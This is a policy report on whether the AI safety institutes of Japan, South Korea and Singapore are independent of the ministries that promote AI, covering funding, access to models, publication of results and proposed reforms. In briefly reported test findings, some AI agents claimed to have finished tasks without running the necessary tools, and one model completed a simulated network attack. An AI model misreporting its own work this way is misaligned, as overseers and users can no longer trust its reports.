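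Japan's institute also plans work that could reduce sales and is hard to explain as marketing. It intends to help the government investigate deepfakes and copyright violations, and to supply technical information that would keep high-risk AI products off the market. The evidence best fits a mild form of the first view, in which the promoting ministry, at least in Japan, justifies safety spending by its commercial results, while the institute does some work for other purposes. The risk is that nobody is responsible for measuring harms that do not affect sales.

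### Did the language come from the host?

Singapore's research centre had its commercial aims before IMDA designated it as the safety institute in 2024. IMDA, which promotes industry, was already one of the centre's funders, so the agency probably helped shape those aims.

Most of the Japanese institute's language came from national policy, which METI helps to write. The institute's phrase about promoting safe and secure use also appears in the stated purpose of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which METI and the communications ministry published in April 2024. The cabinet's innovation strategy that June put competitiveness and safety under one heading. Prime Minister Kishida's four principles for AI rules, which Murakami quoted in October, start with responding to risk and promoting innovation together.

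The AI Act of 2025 and the plan that followed strengthened this language. The Act promotes the development and use of AI, as its title indicates. Under Article 13 the government issues voluntary guidance for companies and the public, and under Article 16 it investigates cases in which AI has violated people's rights. In Saito's diagram, the institute's tests of AI models inform those investigations. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Three months later, the institute's annual report gave almost the same aim for the institute's future work.

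Even the investment goal in the BRIDGE plan came partly from outside METI, which cited the prime minister's instruction to increase joint public and private investment in AI. Saito, whose office belongs to the Cabinet Office, likewise argued that Japan should start by getting people to try AI. Moving the institute from METI to the Cabinet Office would therefore probably not change its language much.

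The South Korean institute's mission of helping companies to compete more likely came from MSIT or from the institute itself than from the AI Basic Act. The National Assembly passed the Act a month after Kim's speech about competitiveness, so it could not have been the source of the speech. Kim had contributed to the legislation and hoped at the opening that it would pass, but Article 12 does not include helping companies to compete among the institute's jobs.

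The host ministry is harder to separate from national policy in South Korea than in Japan, because MSIT is responsible for both the Act and much of the country's AI strategy. Kang Sung-jeon reported that MSIT opened a policy centre at another of its agencies in June 2026 to help carry out the Act and make the country one of the world's top three in AI. The safety institute's mixture of aims is therefore normal for a body under MSIT.

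The Act took effect in January 2026, between Kim's two statements, and may have given the institute more confidence to speak about public harm. But Kim's own explanation was that AI systems had begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so their mistakes could now hurt people outside the conversation.

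## Can an institute judge what its own ministry pays for?

South Korea's institute has tested the AI models that its own ministry, MSIT, is paying companies to build, but neither the institute nor the ministry appears to have published the method or the scores. In the most recent round of the ministry's funding programme, the scoring that decided which teams stayed included no separate points for the institute's findings.

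There is no documented case of a ministry in any of the three countries blocking a test, changing a finding or stopping a report. But the institutes have published so few findings about named models that interference would be hard to notice.

An institute's independence depends on who appoints its head, who employs its staff, who chooses what it tests, who decides what it publishes and who can act on a bad result. The three institutes are freer on some of these points than on others.

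### Who appoints the head and employs the staff?

Akiko Murakami directs Japan's institute and is also an executive at the insurer Sompo. The government created the institute without a statute, so no act of parliament fixes the director's term or limits the grounds for dismissal.

The post at Sompo gives Murakami a career outside the government, which may make it easier to disagree with METI. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because insurers use AI and so have a stake in how strict the institute's guides for companies are. But insurers lose money when they misjudge risks, which gives them a reason to want accurate tests. The conflict would be most direct if the institute tested a product that Sompo used or had invested in, and the director could stand aside in that case. There is no sign that the insurance job has affected the institute's work.

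Many of the institute's staff also have another employer. Some hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, and in April 2026 the government was arranging to lend the institute 13 civil servants for one or two years. An official who will soon return to METI has a reason not to embarrass the ministry. The Cabinet Office asked several ministries for people, so the secondments probably weaken METI's influence over the institute, but they tie the institute more closely to the government as a whole.

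The Cabinet Office has described AISI Japan as a neutral public third party. This is fair with respect to companies, since the institute doesn't sell AI or compete with the firms that use its guides. It is less accurate where the government has an interest. In its annual report, the institute wrote that it works as part of the government and can therefore advance AI safety policy directly. The institute and METI also jointly run the secretariat of the panel that updates the *AI Guidelines for Business*, so their staff already share some work.

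The South Korean institute's first eight staff came on loan from its host, ETRI, according to Asia Business Daily. The institute was planned to grow to 18 people by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. The AI Basic Act gives it a firmer legal footing than Japan's institute has, but that does not by itself protect its head. ITIF's summary of Article 12 covers the institute's ministry and tasks, and mentions no fixed term or other protection for the head.

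Singapore's arrangement is different because the institute was a university centre first. Lam Kwok Yan already ran the Digital Trust Centre when IMDA designated it as the institute, so the agency took on an existing director along with the centre. University researchers usually expect to publish their work, and they can move to another project without leaving their employer. These are advantages over being a civil servant on loan, but they protect the researchers more than the institute, because IMDA helps fund the centre and the centre's current grant is due to end in September 2027.

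### Who chooses what to test?

South Korea's institute can choose which risks to study but has much less choice over which models it tests. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*, the institute draws on international discussions to define the risks that need attention at national level. Its examples include models that could get around human oversight or help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The institute can download and test open models for these abilities without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

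The institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Kim Dong-won in November 2026 that developers do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. Kim Myuhng-joo thought the institute would need diplomacy and new rules, as well as better testing skills, to get access.

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that, by the ministry's own figures, the institute had tested 42 domestic and foreign models by August 2026, none of them before release. South Korea then had no legal channel for the institute to receive a model early. This seems to contradict Kim, whose list of achievements includes checks before Kakao and the National Assembly began using AI systems. Both could be true if those systems ran on models already available, or if some of the checks took place after August.

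The host ministry probably does not explain the lack of early access. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, and Money Today reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all take part in its pre-release tests. On 4 August the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models. The British institute, whose host also promotes technology companies, received an OpenAI model before its release and tested it on a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack, which would have taken an expert about 20 hours, in two of ten attempts.

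The South Korean ministry is involved in the institute's dealings with foreign developers. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *No More "Blind" Evaluations*, describes three agreements from that spring. Google DeepMind signed with MSIT in April, OpenAI signed with the institute on 17 June, and Anthropic signed with MSIT a day later. The agreement with Anthropic covers red-teaming of AI agents and tests of misuse in Korean. According to Lee, none of the three companies promises to hand over models before release. Japan's institute signed its own memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025.

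The Japanese government has a more formal say over its institute's agenda. AISI Japan says it works from instructions on government policy from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. This arrangement does not forbid it to test a model that METI has funded, but it might be able to do so only if someone in the government wanted the test. In Singapore, IMDA's officials would not need to issue instructions, because they take part in the institute's work themselves.

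A ministry can also improve an institute's access to models. MSIT gives the teams in its domestic programme money, data or computing power, and can therefore ask them to submit to tests. This support makes people doubt the results, but it is probably also how the institute came to test the teams' models when other companies were not volunteering.

### Who decides what to publish?

In January 2025 Kim Myuhng-joo said that the institute would evaluate AI services but would not disclose the results, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. Kim, who wanted common international standards, pointed out that institutions used different criteria and tools. These differences are a good reason not to publish rankings that readers might misinterpret, but a weaker reason to withhold, say, a finding that a model gives working instructions for a cyberattack.

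Kim also planned to build a system for finding and managing AI risks with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao. LG AI Research later competed in MSIT's programme, so the institute had planned to work with one of the companies whose models it would be asked to judge. Testers can learn from such cooperation how a developer's systems fail, but the developer also gets to know the testers.

The first published test of a named model came out on 29 December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that MSIT itself announced the result. Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the South Korean company Kakao, had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the test did not show how Kanana compared with the best models of the day. MSIT also divided its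 graphics processors among three cloud companies, one of which is Kakao.

The result may be perfectly accurate. The difficulty is that readers saw one favourable result and couldn't see the others. Suppose that half of an institute's tests go badly, and that companies agree to publish 90 per cent of the good results but only 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then the share of bad results among those published is

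(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 per cent.

Half the models failed, but a reader would think that one in ten did, even though the institute had reported every published result honestly.

In May 2026 the institute published a list of the 42 models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. According to Lee Na-yeon, the list gave little more than the models' names and the subjects of the tests. The institute published its first detailed report on 15 June. It and its Singaporean counterpart had tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Some agents did their tasks well but handled the data badly, and some claimed to have finished a job without running the necessary tools. The report identified the models only as A, B and C, so companies could not use it to avoid the worst one.

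Kim then announced a more open policy. The institute would publish as much as possible about future tests unless the developer objected, and might leave out a model's name on request. On paper, this gives the veto to the developer, not the ministry. But the policy does not settle what happens when MSIT has paid for the model and would prefer that the results not be published, while the developer has no strong view.

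People in the industry told Lee Na-yeon they suspected that the earlier secrecy had to do with the domestic programme, because publishing results would have exposed a gap between foreign companies' models and those MSIT was supporting. This is the closest thing to an allegation that the ministry's interests affected publication, but it is fairly weak evidence. The people are unnamed, and they were guessing at a motive and did not describe an order from the ministry. An institute that needed companies' goodwill might have kept the results secret anyway.

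In defence of its record, MSIT told Money Today that public institutes very rarely publish tests of commercial models, that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore and four others had not done so at all. This comparison makes South Korea look better than it should. The same article describes the British institute's published results for the OpenAI model, and by the end of October Japan's institute had published results for named Chinese and American models.

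Those Japanese results also fit the prediction that an institute will criticise foreign models more readily than domestic ones. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese models were freely available and good enough at cyberattacks to be worth testing. The prediction needs a harder test, such as an evaluation of a domestic model of similar ability.

### How South Korea tested its own programme

MSIT's programme supports "independent foundation models", large general-purpose models that South Korean teams build themselves and others can adapt. Five teams, one of which included ETRI, began work in August 2025. ETRI said it was the only government research institute the ministry had selected. Its team, led by the company NC AI, was training a model with 100 billion parameters. The National Information Society Agency supplied data, and another public agency supplied graphics processors.

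ETRI was therefore competing in the programme while it hosted the institute that would test the programme's models. By the second round, in August 2026, NC AI's team was no longer competing. The institute may have judged its host's work if it tested the models before that team left, but if it tested them later, only the ministry still had an interest in the results.

Kim Myuhng-joo confirmed in November 2026 that the institute had carried out the programme's safety evaluation. The interview with Kim Dong-won does not give the date, the names of the models, the tests or the scores. So it is unclear whether the institute used fixed questions, red-teaming or simulated tasks for AI agents, and whether every team took the same tests.

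More is known about how MSIT chose which teams would continue. *Detailed Second-Round Scores Published* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) lists the components of the score, which the ministry released on 20 August.

| Part of the score | Points available | Average of the four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| NIA's benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
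| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

The safety institute does not appear in the table, and it had no hidden share of the points. The table's five averages add up to 68.84. MSIT released the total scores a week later, and Lee Seung-hyun (2026) lists them in a column for ZDNet Korea: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG AI Research and 65.8 for Motif Technologies. These totals average 68.83, so the five parts account for the whole score.

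Safety did count for something, because it was one of seven fields in NIA's benchmark, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. But it cannot have decided which team had to leave. The four scores on that benchmark averaged 13.05 and none was higher than 13.4, so the lowest can't have been below

4 × 13.05 − 3 × 13.4 = 12.0.

The best and worst teams were therefore at most 1.4 points apart on the entire benchmark. Motif, which the ministry eliminated, finished 3.2 points behind LG, the next team up, so it would have come last even if MSIT had left out NIA's benchmark.

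The institute's findings could still have reached the ten experts, who controlled the most points. However, the experts graded the teams' strategy and technology, their results and plans, and their likely contribution to the economy and society. They also checked that each model met a minimum standard for being home-grown, but Seo mentions no such minimum for safety.

Perhaps the institute was never supposed to help choose the winners. Kim presents its pre-release work as a way to find and fix weaknesses early, and the institute may have given its findings privately to the teams. A developer might be more open with a tester who cannot make it lose its place in the programme. If so, the tests could have made the models safer without affecting the competition, but outsiders could not know this unless someone published the flaws and the fixes.

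### What the row over Motif showed about disclosure

The ministry's handling of the other scores suggests how it might treat a bad safety result. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that MSIT released the detailed scores only after people complained that they could not see how it had judged the teams. Even then, it named only the best team in each part and gave the average. The full totals came out on 27 August, without advance notice, after Motif lodged an objection.

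MSIT said the programme was meant to help companies grow, not simply to rank them. It told Seo that it had weighed fairness and transparency against the direct and indirect effects of disclosure on the companies. A ministry that promotes industry can reasonably worry that a low score will scare away a start-up's investors. But the same reasoning would favour keeping a bad safety result secret, even though users and bystanders would bear the risk.

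Motif had an unusually strong case because part of the evidence was already public. MSIT had commissioned an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, to test the four models, and the firm published the results on its own index. Seo reported before the decision that Motif's model scored 47, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. In the ministry's scoring, Motif was about 3 points above its rivals' average on this part and about 7 below it on everything else.

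In response to the complaint, Kim Kyung-man, who runs MSIT's AI policy office, said that the companies had agreed to the weights in advance and that the ministry had raised the points for usefulness from 10 to 15 to reflect the programme's purpose (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *Bae Kyung-hoon: Evaluation Method to Be Reviewed*). An official had warned earlier that developers can tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark. MSIT promised to rule on the objection within 15 days, concentrating on whether it had followed its procedures. Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) reports that the ministry promised a transparent review.

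None of this shows that MSIT treated Motif unfairly. People could argue about the decision because they had scores from a tester whose publications the ministry did not control. They have no comparable safety scores for the same four models, although a public institute has tested models in the programme.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the government would review its 18-month-old method of evaluating the teams. For the third round, officials intend to agree on a "moving target" with the companies so that the criteria keep up with the technology. They gave agents, difficult reasoning and coding as examples of what had changed. This approach may produce better models, but it also means the companies will help decide how the ministry measures them.

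In October the ministry also raised its ambitions. Park Jong-jin reports that it split the programme into two tracks, one for advanced models and one for spreading specialised models through industry. The first is meant to overtake the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The more publicly a ministry commits to such a goal, the more embarrassing a serious safety failure in one of its models would be.

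### The models that METI and IMDA support

Japan has a similar conflict of interest on a larger scale, but it has had little chance to affect the institute's work so far. Noetra has only begun to build the domestic model that METI is paying for, and in March 2026 the institute was still only aiming to evaluate models on its own. The institute's silence about the models that METI had supported since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it is reluctant to judge them.

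That excuse will no longer hold once Noetra's model is available. The institute has since tested how well foreign models can write attack code, and it could run the same test on a Japanese one. If it does so and publishes the result, it will have done what South Korea's institute has not. If it keeps testing only foreign models even then, people will have more reason to be suspicious.

Some of the safety institute's partners are also close to the developers. The research institute AIST has a partnership agreement with the safety institute and is helping Noetra. The safety institute's language-model benchmark project aims to define test procedures from the developer's point of view. Developers' help is valuable because they know where their models tend to fail, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass. An outsider who knew the models well might add questions that developers would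 rather avoid.

IPA's role in the state's financing of Rapidus is a less direct conflict of interest, because a bad result for one chatbot would have little effect on the value of a chip factory. IPA's managers might still worry that a finding would slow the adoption of AI and so reduce demand for chips, but that effect would be indirect. The conflict would be more serious if the institute began to assess the security of AI hardware. METI would remain the main source of chip subsidies even if another body hosted the institute.

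Singapore has fewer such models, and a single agency, IMDA, both supports one family of them and forms part of the safety institute. The family, MERaLiON, handles speech and text in Southeast Asian languages. The institute specialises in testing how models behave in different languages, so MERaLiON would be an obvious model for it to test. The institute has published no known test of it, and there is no known evidence that IMDA prevented one.

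IMDA also has an interest in Moonshot, the testing tool. If the institute used Moonshot to test MERaLiON, IMDA would have backed both the model and the test, and would be a partner in reporting the result. Moonshot is open source, so others can at least inspect the questions and repeat the test. Because IMDA works with companies to get them to adopt AI, a harsh finding about one of them could make the next partnership harder to arrange.

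Private testers could take over some of the work. *AI Gets a "Safety Check" Before Release Too* (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026) reports on a visit to AIDX, a Singapore testing company with about 10,000 test cases for risks including threatening content, cultural bias and personal data. AIDX's founder argued that a safe model does not guarantee that a service built on it is safe, which is a good reason to have more testers than one small institute. A private tester has no ministry to please, but it will have its own conflict of interest if the developer pays it.

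### Who acts on a bad result?

None of the three institutes can approve or stop a release. In South Korea, the company and the government decide what to do about the institute's findings, as Kim Myuhng-joo stressed to Kim Dong-won.

This division of work makes sense for an ordinary commercial model, since a tester with no stake in the decision can concentrate on the facts. It is less reassuring for a model the government has paid for, because the sponsor must also respond to the evidence. MSIT could drop a team, take back its graphics processors or require fixes before the next round. That gives the ministry more power over these models than over almost any others, but it also has more to lose if it uses that power.

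The situation in Japan and Singapore is similar, though neither government has had to address the question publicly. METI could attach conditions to its support for Noetra, and IMDA could do the same with MERaLiON, but their institutes can only advise them. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the other ministries would probably also learn of a serious finding, because they share the institute's governance. METI would therefore find it harder to suppress a result than a ministry in sole charge would.

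Legislators and outside experts have criticised this lack of independence mainly in South Korea. The legislator Lee Jung-heon objected to the institute's place under ETRI, and ITIF wanted the institute to publish its findings. But neither accused the ministry of interfering in a particular test.

The officials' replies have mostly been about transparency. MSIT pointed to the Kanana results, and Kim promised to publish more. When Money Today asked whether the government would introduce pre-release tests like those in the United States, the ministry did not answer. Publishing more would help with the complaint about secrecy, but it would not change who employs the testers or who has to act on their findings. If the institute found a dangerous ability in South Korea's planned advanced model, the ministry led by Bae, who proposed the project, would decide what to do.

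## What changes have been proposed, and what would they fix?

Japan has gone furthest, with plans to double the staff of its AI safety institute. Its government is also studying whether the Cabinet Office should supervise the institute together with METI, and is working out legal duties for companies that provide the most capable AI models. South Korea's institute has asked for a sealed-off test facility and better access to unreleased models, and one legislator wants it to control its own budget and hiring. It is unclear whether Singapore plans anything similar. So far, none of the three governments appears to want to move its institute out of the promoting ministry altogether.

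### Japan's staff targets

On 19 December 2025 a committee of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party published urgent proposals for the country's AI safety institute. The committee wanted AI developers around the world to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. Other public agencies and private companies would help with the tests until the institute built up its own research base.

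Developers would not have to ask the Japanese institute for tests. They can already go to the British or American institute, so the Japanese one would have to offer something extra, such as thorough tests in Japanese.

The party, the prime minister and the Cabinet Office all took Britain's institute as their model, but they set different targets for a staff of about 30.

| Source | Target | Deadline |
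|---|---|---|
| Party committee, December 2025 | 60 | As soon as possible |
| Prime Minister Takaichi, December 2025 | 200 | None |
| AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | About double the current staff | At once |
| Cabinet Office roadmap, April 2026 | 60, then 100 | Fiscal 2026, then fiscal 2028 |

The party's target and the Basic Plan's are the same in practice. The roadmap would add 20 people a year after fiscal 2026, and at that rate the institute would reach the prime minister's figure of 200 in fiscal 2033. Britain's institute was aiming for 300 when the Cabinet Office made the comparison, so Japan would probably still be behind.

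Reaching even the target of 60 staff depends on recruitment. If all 31 current staff stay and the 13 civil servants on loan from the government arrive, the institute still has to find 16 more people. The Cabinet Office's *Response to the Proposals of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee* assigned METI and IPA to change the pay rules so that the institute could offer high and flexible salaries.

In May the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) repeated the party committee's requests for staff, pay and secure funding, which suggests that the committee did not think the government had met them. The white paper also calls for METI to bring a domestic AI system up to the level of the world's best by 2027, so the party evidently sees no problem with METI both building a model and hosting the institute that might test it.

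Japan's government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan in June, only six months after the original. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026), the government was worried about cyberattacks that use advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. The government wanted the cabinet to approve it soon after a public consultation.

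### Japan's plan for binding duties

Japan's AI Act, fully in force since September 2025, gives the government little power over companies. After an investigation under Article 16, the government can only offer guidance or advice, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Some companies have refused to cooperate with these investigations.

The white paper proposed penalties for companies that defy requests under Article 16. It also argued that Japan should stop waiting for a serious accident before writing a law. In October the Cabinet Office set up a seven-member working group to review the Act. Three of its members, the scholar Naoto Ikegai and the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, had also served on the party committee's working group, so the similarity between the two sets of ideas is unsurprising.

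The Cabinet Office group produced an outline on 18 November 2026. As Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported, the amended law would cover five things:

- Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures.
- They would have to report serious harm and answer the state's requests for information.
- The state could recommend safety measures and then order them.
- Companies that broke the reporting duty or an order would face penalties.
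- The AI safety institute would have a larger role.

The working group calls the penalties "indirect". The state could penalize a company only for failing to provide information or take specific measures when asked, not simply for neglecting safety.

The duties would apply to models capable enough to play a central part in a major cyberattack or in terrorism using, for example, chemical or biological weapons. They would also cover models that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Foreign companies would have the same duties if enough people in Japan used their services. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model would probably have lighter duties, or none.

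The outline does not define "highly capable". The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and some American states use a threshold of 10²⁶. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that a member at the working group's first meeting expected the amount of computing needed to fall and wanted a test of what models can do. If Japan adopts such a test, the institute is the obvious candidate to carry it out.

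The companies the group consulted disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model developer, worried that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if the law did not reach foreign ones.

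The outline gives no date for a bill and no maximum penalty. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in October that the government's AI and digital reform council, which also has the review on its agenda, planned to settle the details of stronger AI governance only after the New Year.

### Who would give the orders?

The working group would give the new powers to "the state", without naming a ministry. The Cabinet Office is the most likely choice, since it is running the review and the party wants it to enforce Article 16. But this was still undecided in the autumn. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Minutes of the AI Reform Council's First Meeting* (2026) reports that experts on the reform council asked the government to clarify who leads on regulation. METI might also want some of the powers, because it oversees the information technology industry.

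The outline does not explain the institute's larger role, but the Cabinet Office's April draft gives more detail. In the draft, the institute would support investigations under Article 16, check whether new models could help people do serious harm, and give technical advice to officials writing rules. Its work would include testing new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements, and later testing whether models can help make chemical and biological weapons. The institute would therefore provide evidence to another body, which would issue any orders.

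The November outline also gives the state no right to test a model before release. The state could demand information about a model, but possibly not the model itself. Access would still depend on agreements with developers, or on developers asking for tests, as the party hopes they will.

If the Cabinet Office gave the orders while METI hosted the testers, METI could not block an order but might still influence the test results it was based on. Companies would also have more reason to lobby the institute. The planned law would therefore make the institute's independence more important but do little to protect it.

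METI would have a stake in such a test if the domestic model it is funding became capable enough to fall under the law. Nihon Jiji Shimbun mentions no exemption for government-backed models. The working group is considering exempting services whose specialised purpose keeps the risk low. METI wants a general model that others can build on, so this exemption may cover some robots that use the model but probably not the model itself.

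### What South Korea's institute has asked for

MSIT said in October 2026 that it would announce AI safety measures in December, according to Edaily. By October the government had already drafted its 2027 budget, so any measure that needs a lot of new money may have to draw on existing programmes or wait for a supplementary budget.

The institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said in the November interview with Kim Dong-won that the institute needs the shared test facility, which would have the equipment to run AI systems and a set of evaluation tools. The facility has to be isolated because an AI agent trying to break into a simulated system could otherwise damage a real one. It would allow more demanding tests but would not give the institute any new right to obtain models.

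Kim Myuhng-joo hopes to gain that access through diplomacy and new rules, and also wants better evidence after accidents. Logs of an agent's instructions and actions would show whether the user or the AI was at fault. Kim also wants a procedure for getting the relevant information and investigating when an accident abroad affects South Korean users. This could be easier to achieve than access before release, because a company will find it harder to refuse after an accident.

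The legislator Lee Jung-heon came closest to proposing a separate legal body. He wanted the law to give the institute control of its own money and hiring. It is unclear whether this has led to a bill. In the November interview, Kim did not ask to leave ETRI.

### Singapore's next decision

Singapore's institute has no reform plan, but the grant that pays for its host, the Digital Trust Centre, is due to end in September 2027. IMDA and the National Research Foundation could renew the grant as a single sum, find other funding, or set aside part of a new grant for AI safety. Setting aside a sum for AI safety would at least let the public see how much the country spends on its institute.

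A new grant could require the centre to publish its test results and let its director choose some of the tests, but IMDA would still be both a funder and a working partner. Nobody is known to have proposed such a grant.

### Five remedies compared

The table shows which problem each remedy would address. "Option" marks a remedy that nobody is known to have proposed for that country.

| Remedy | Money | Stated purpose | Independence | How far it has gone |
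|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money under the same host | Yes | No | Slightly | Under way in Japan; requested in South Korea; option in Singapore |
| Protected budget line | Yes | No | Partly | Party proposal in Japan; option in South Korea and Singapore |
| Right to publish | No | Indirectly | Yes | Proposed for South Korea by ITIF; option in Japan and Singapore |
| Move to the cabinet office | Perhaps | Probably not | Partly | Shared supervision under study in Japan; option in South Korea and Singapore |
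| Separate statutory body | Not by itself | Yes, if the law sets it | Yes | Partly proposed in South Korea; option in Japan and Singapore |

#### More money under the same host

More funding is the quickest fix and has the most support. Japan's prime minister, governing party and Cabinet Office all want a bigger institute, and South Korean legislators from the governing party have criticised how little money theirs receives. It would also let the institutes keep their links with researchers at IPA, ETRI and NTU.

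More funding could also make an institute a little more independent, since one with its own computers and testing tools relies less on developers and partner agencies. But the host would still control the funds, and METI has already justified some of the Japanese institute's new work on the grounds that it should attract investment.

A larger budget also brings more requests. Experts consulted by the Cabinet Office in early 2026 hoped the institute would advise companies, support national security policy and calm public fears about AI. The Cabinet Office recorded doubts that the institute had the resources to do all this. One expert suggested that Cabinet Office officials explain the risks to the public if the institute could not. Another objected to trying to remove people's fears, and thought the government should describe the risks accurately and let users decide.

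#### A protected budget line

A budget line in the institute's own name would make it harder for a host to move money quietly to other work. Japan's party committee made a similar proposal when it asked for stable operating grants from both METI and the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office has promised to study long-term funding. A Cabinet Office grant might also let the institute receive some of its money directly, rather than through METI as it does now.

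One version would tie safety spending to promotion. If South Korea set aside 1 per cent of what MSIT plans to spend on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, the sum would be

6,149 billion won × 0.01 ≈ 61.5 billion won.

That is more than twice the ministry's planned spending on safety and trust, and about seven times the institute's 2026 budget. The institute could not spend that much well right away. Its budget would also rise and fall each year with the number of graphics processors the ministry bought, although its testing work would not.

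A fixed sum would be easier to plan with. The budget line should name the institute, because MSIT could count cybersecurity programmes it already runs under a line called "AI safety". Finance officials may object to any protected line because it limits what they can cut in a bad year. A fixed sum would not improve model access or change how the institute describes its purpose.

#### A right to publish

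ITIF has proposed that South Korea's AI safety institute publish its findings about AI systems already in use. Kim Myuhng-joo has also promised more openness, but would let developers object. A legal right to publish would go further if it stopped both the developer and the ministry from blocking a report. The institute could still leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

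The main drawback is that the institutes could lose access to models. A company that shares its model voluntarily may stop after a bad report, and smaller institutes have less to offer in return than Britain's. In Japan, SB Intuitions has already asked the government to be careful with trade secrets, and the working group agreed that advanced developers have many of them.

This problem is much smaller for government-backed models, because METI, MSIT and IMDA could make a safety test and a published result a condition of their funding. The Japanese white paper already measures METI's goal for its domestic model against Artificial Analysis's public index of AI capability, but the recommendation has no equivalent score for safety. Adding one would cost little and would cover the models where the conflict of interest is greatest.

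Publication could affect an institute's purpose indirectly, because readers would judge it by its findings rather than its slogans. The right to publish would also have to cover how the institute reached its conclusions. Experts are now revising the list of AI risks in Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Risk Working Group Reaches Draft Classification After Three Meetings* (2026), IPA, METI's agency, published the minutes of the latest meeting, but the secretariat's papers for all three remained closed. The Cabinet Office group reviewing the AI Act has been more open, publishing its outline and the submissions from four of the six companies. Two panels are too few to show that the Cabinet Office is generally more open than IPA, but a draft list of risks hardly seems more sensitive than a draft law.

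#### A move to the cabinet office

Japan's party committee proposed joint supervision, which would leave the staff at IPA. This would require a change in the law that is not among the five items in the November outline, although the government could include it in the institute's "larger role". METI's view of the proposal is not publicly known.

Shared supervision would give the institute a second source of money and someone to appeal to if METI objected to a test. It would help less if the prime minister's office also wanted the domestic model to succeed, as it may, since Prime Minister Takaichi told METI to develop one.

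It would probably not change the institute's purpose either. The Cabinet Office's April draft gave the institute three missions and put the two about promotion first: spreading good AI products, and speeding up innovation and strengthening competitiveness. The third was preventing harm to people's lives and property or to national security.

The expert panel above the AI Act working group is also responsible for both AI adoption and AI risk. At its meeting on 26 October, it discussed the review of the law and a vision of how AI would be used in government, industry and daily life by 2030. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government's AI Strategy Panel Presents Draft Vision for 2030* (2026) reports that the rate of adoption and use of generative AI in healthcare, nursing care and welfare is 8.9 per cent, so the panel has good reason to consider adoption.

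Moving the institute's staff into the Cabinet Office would have more drawbacks than sharing supervision. They would lose daily contact with IPA's engineers and might come under civil-service pay, just as METI and IPA are trying to offer higher pay. The Cabinet Office's AI policy team is so small that the white paper recommends at least doubling its staff. The party also wants the government to consider gradually merging that team with the Digital Agency, which promotes AI within the government, so the institute could end up under another promoting ministry.

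Moving South Korea's institute to the president's AI strategy committee would separate it from the ministry that funds domestic models, but the committee has its own goal of making the country a leading AI power. Moving Singapore's institute to the prime minister's office would put it further from the industry than it is under IMDA, although its researchers would presumably still work at the university.

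#### A separate statutory body

A law could give an institute its own budget, staff and purpose, protect its head from dismissal and guarantee its right to publish. Japan did much of this for its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident. Such a law would protect an institute's independence more than any other proposed change, and Lee Jung-heon's proposal for South Korea would provide some of these protections.

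Legislators could make an institute legally independent and still give it too little money. Developers could also still refuse to let it test their models unless the law required them to cooperate.

A small organisation would also spend more of its budget on administration. Even inside IPA, the Japanese institute wants three of its 13 borrowed civil servants to handle work such as planning, accounts and recruitment. South Korea's institute would have to replace whatever services it gets from ETRI, and some researchers might prefer to stay with a large laboratory. These problems would matter less to an institute of 200 people than to one of 30.

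Japan could get some of the benefit without creating a new body. The government has yet to decide what the amended AI Act will say about the institute, so it could use the Act to give the director a fixed term, let the director choose which models to test and protect the right to publish. This option also comes from this report's analysis. It would leave IPA in charge of offices and payroll, where its expertise is useful and the conflict of interest is small.

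The promoting ministries have a commercial reason to accept such limits on their power. Kim Myuhng-joo wants other countries to recognise South Korean test results, and Anthropic asked Japan for a system in which one evaluation would count everywhere. A foreign government is more likely to accept a result if the ministry that paid for the model could not have changed the result.
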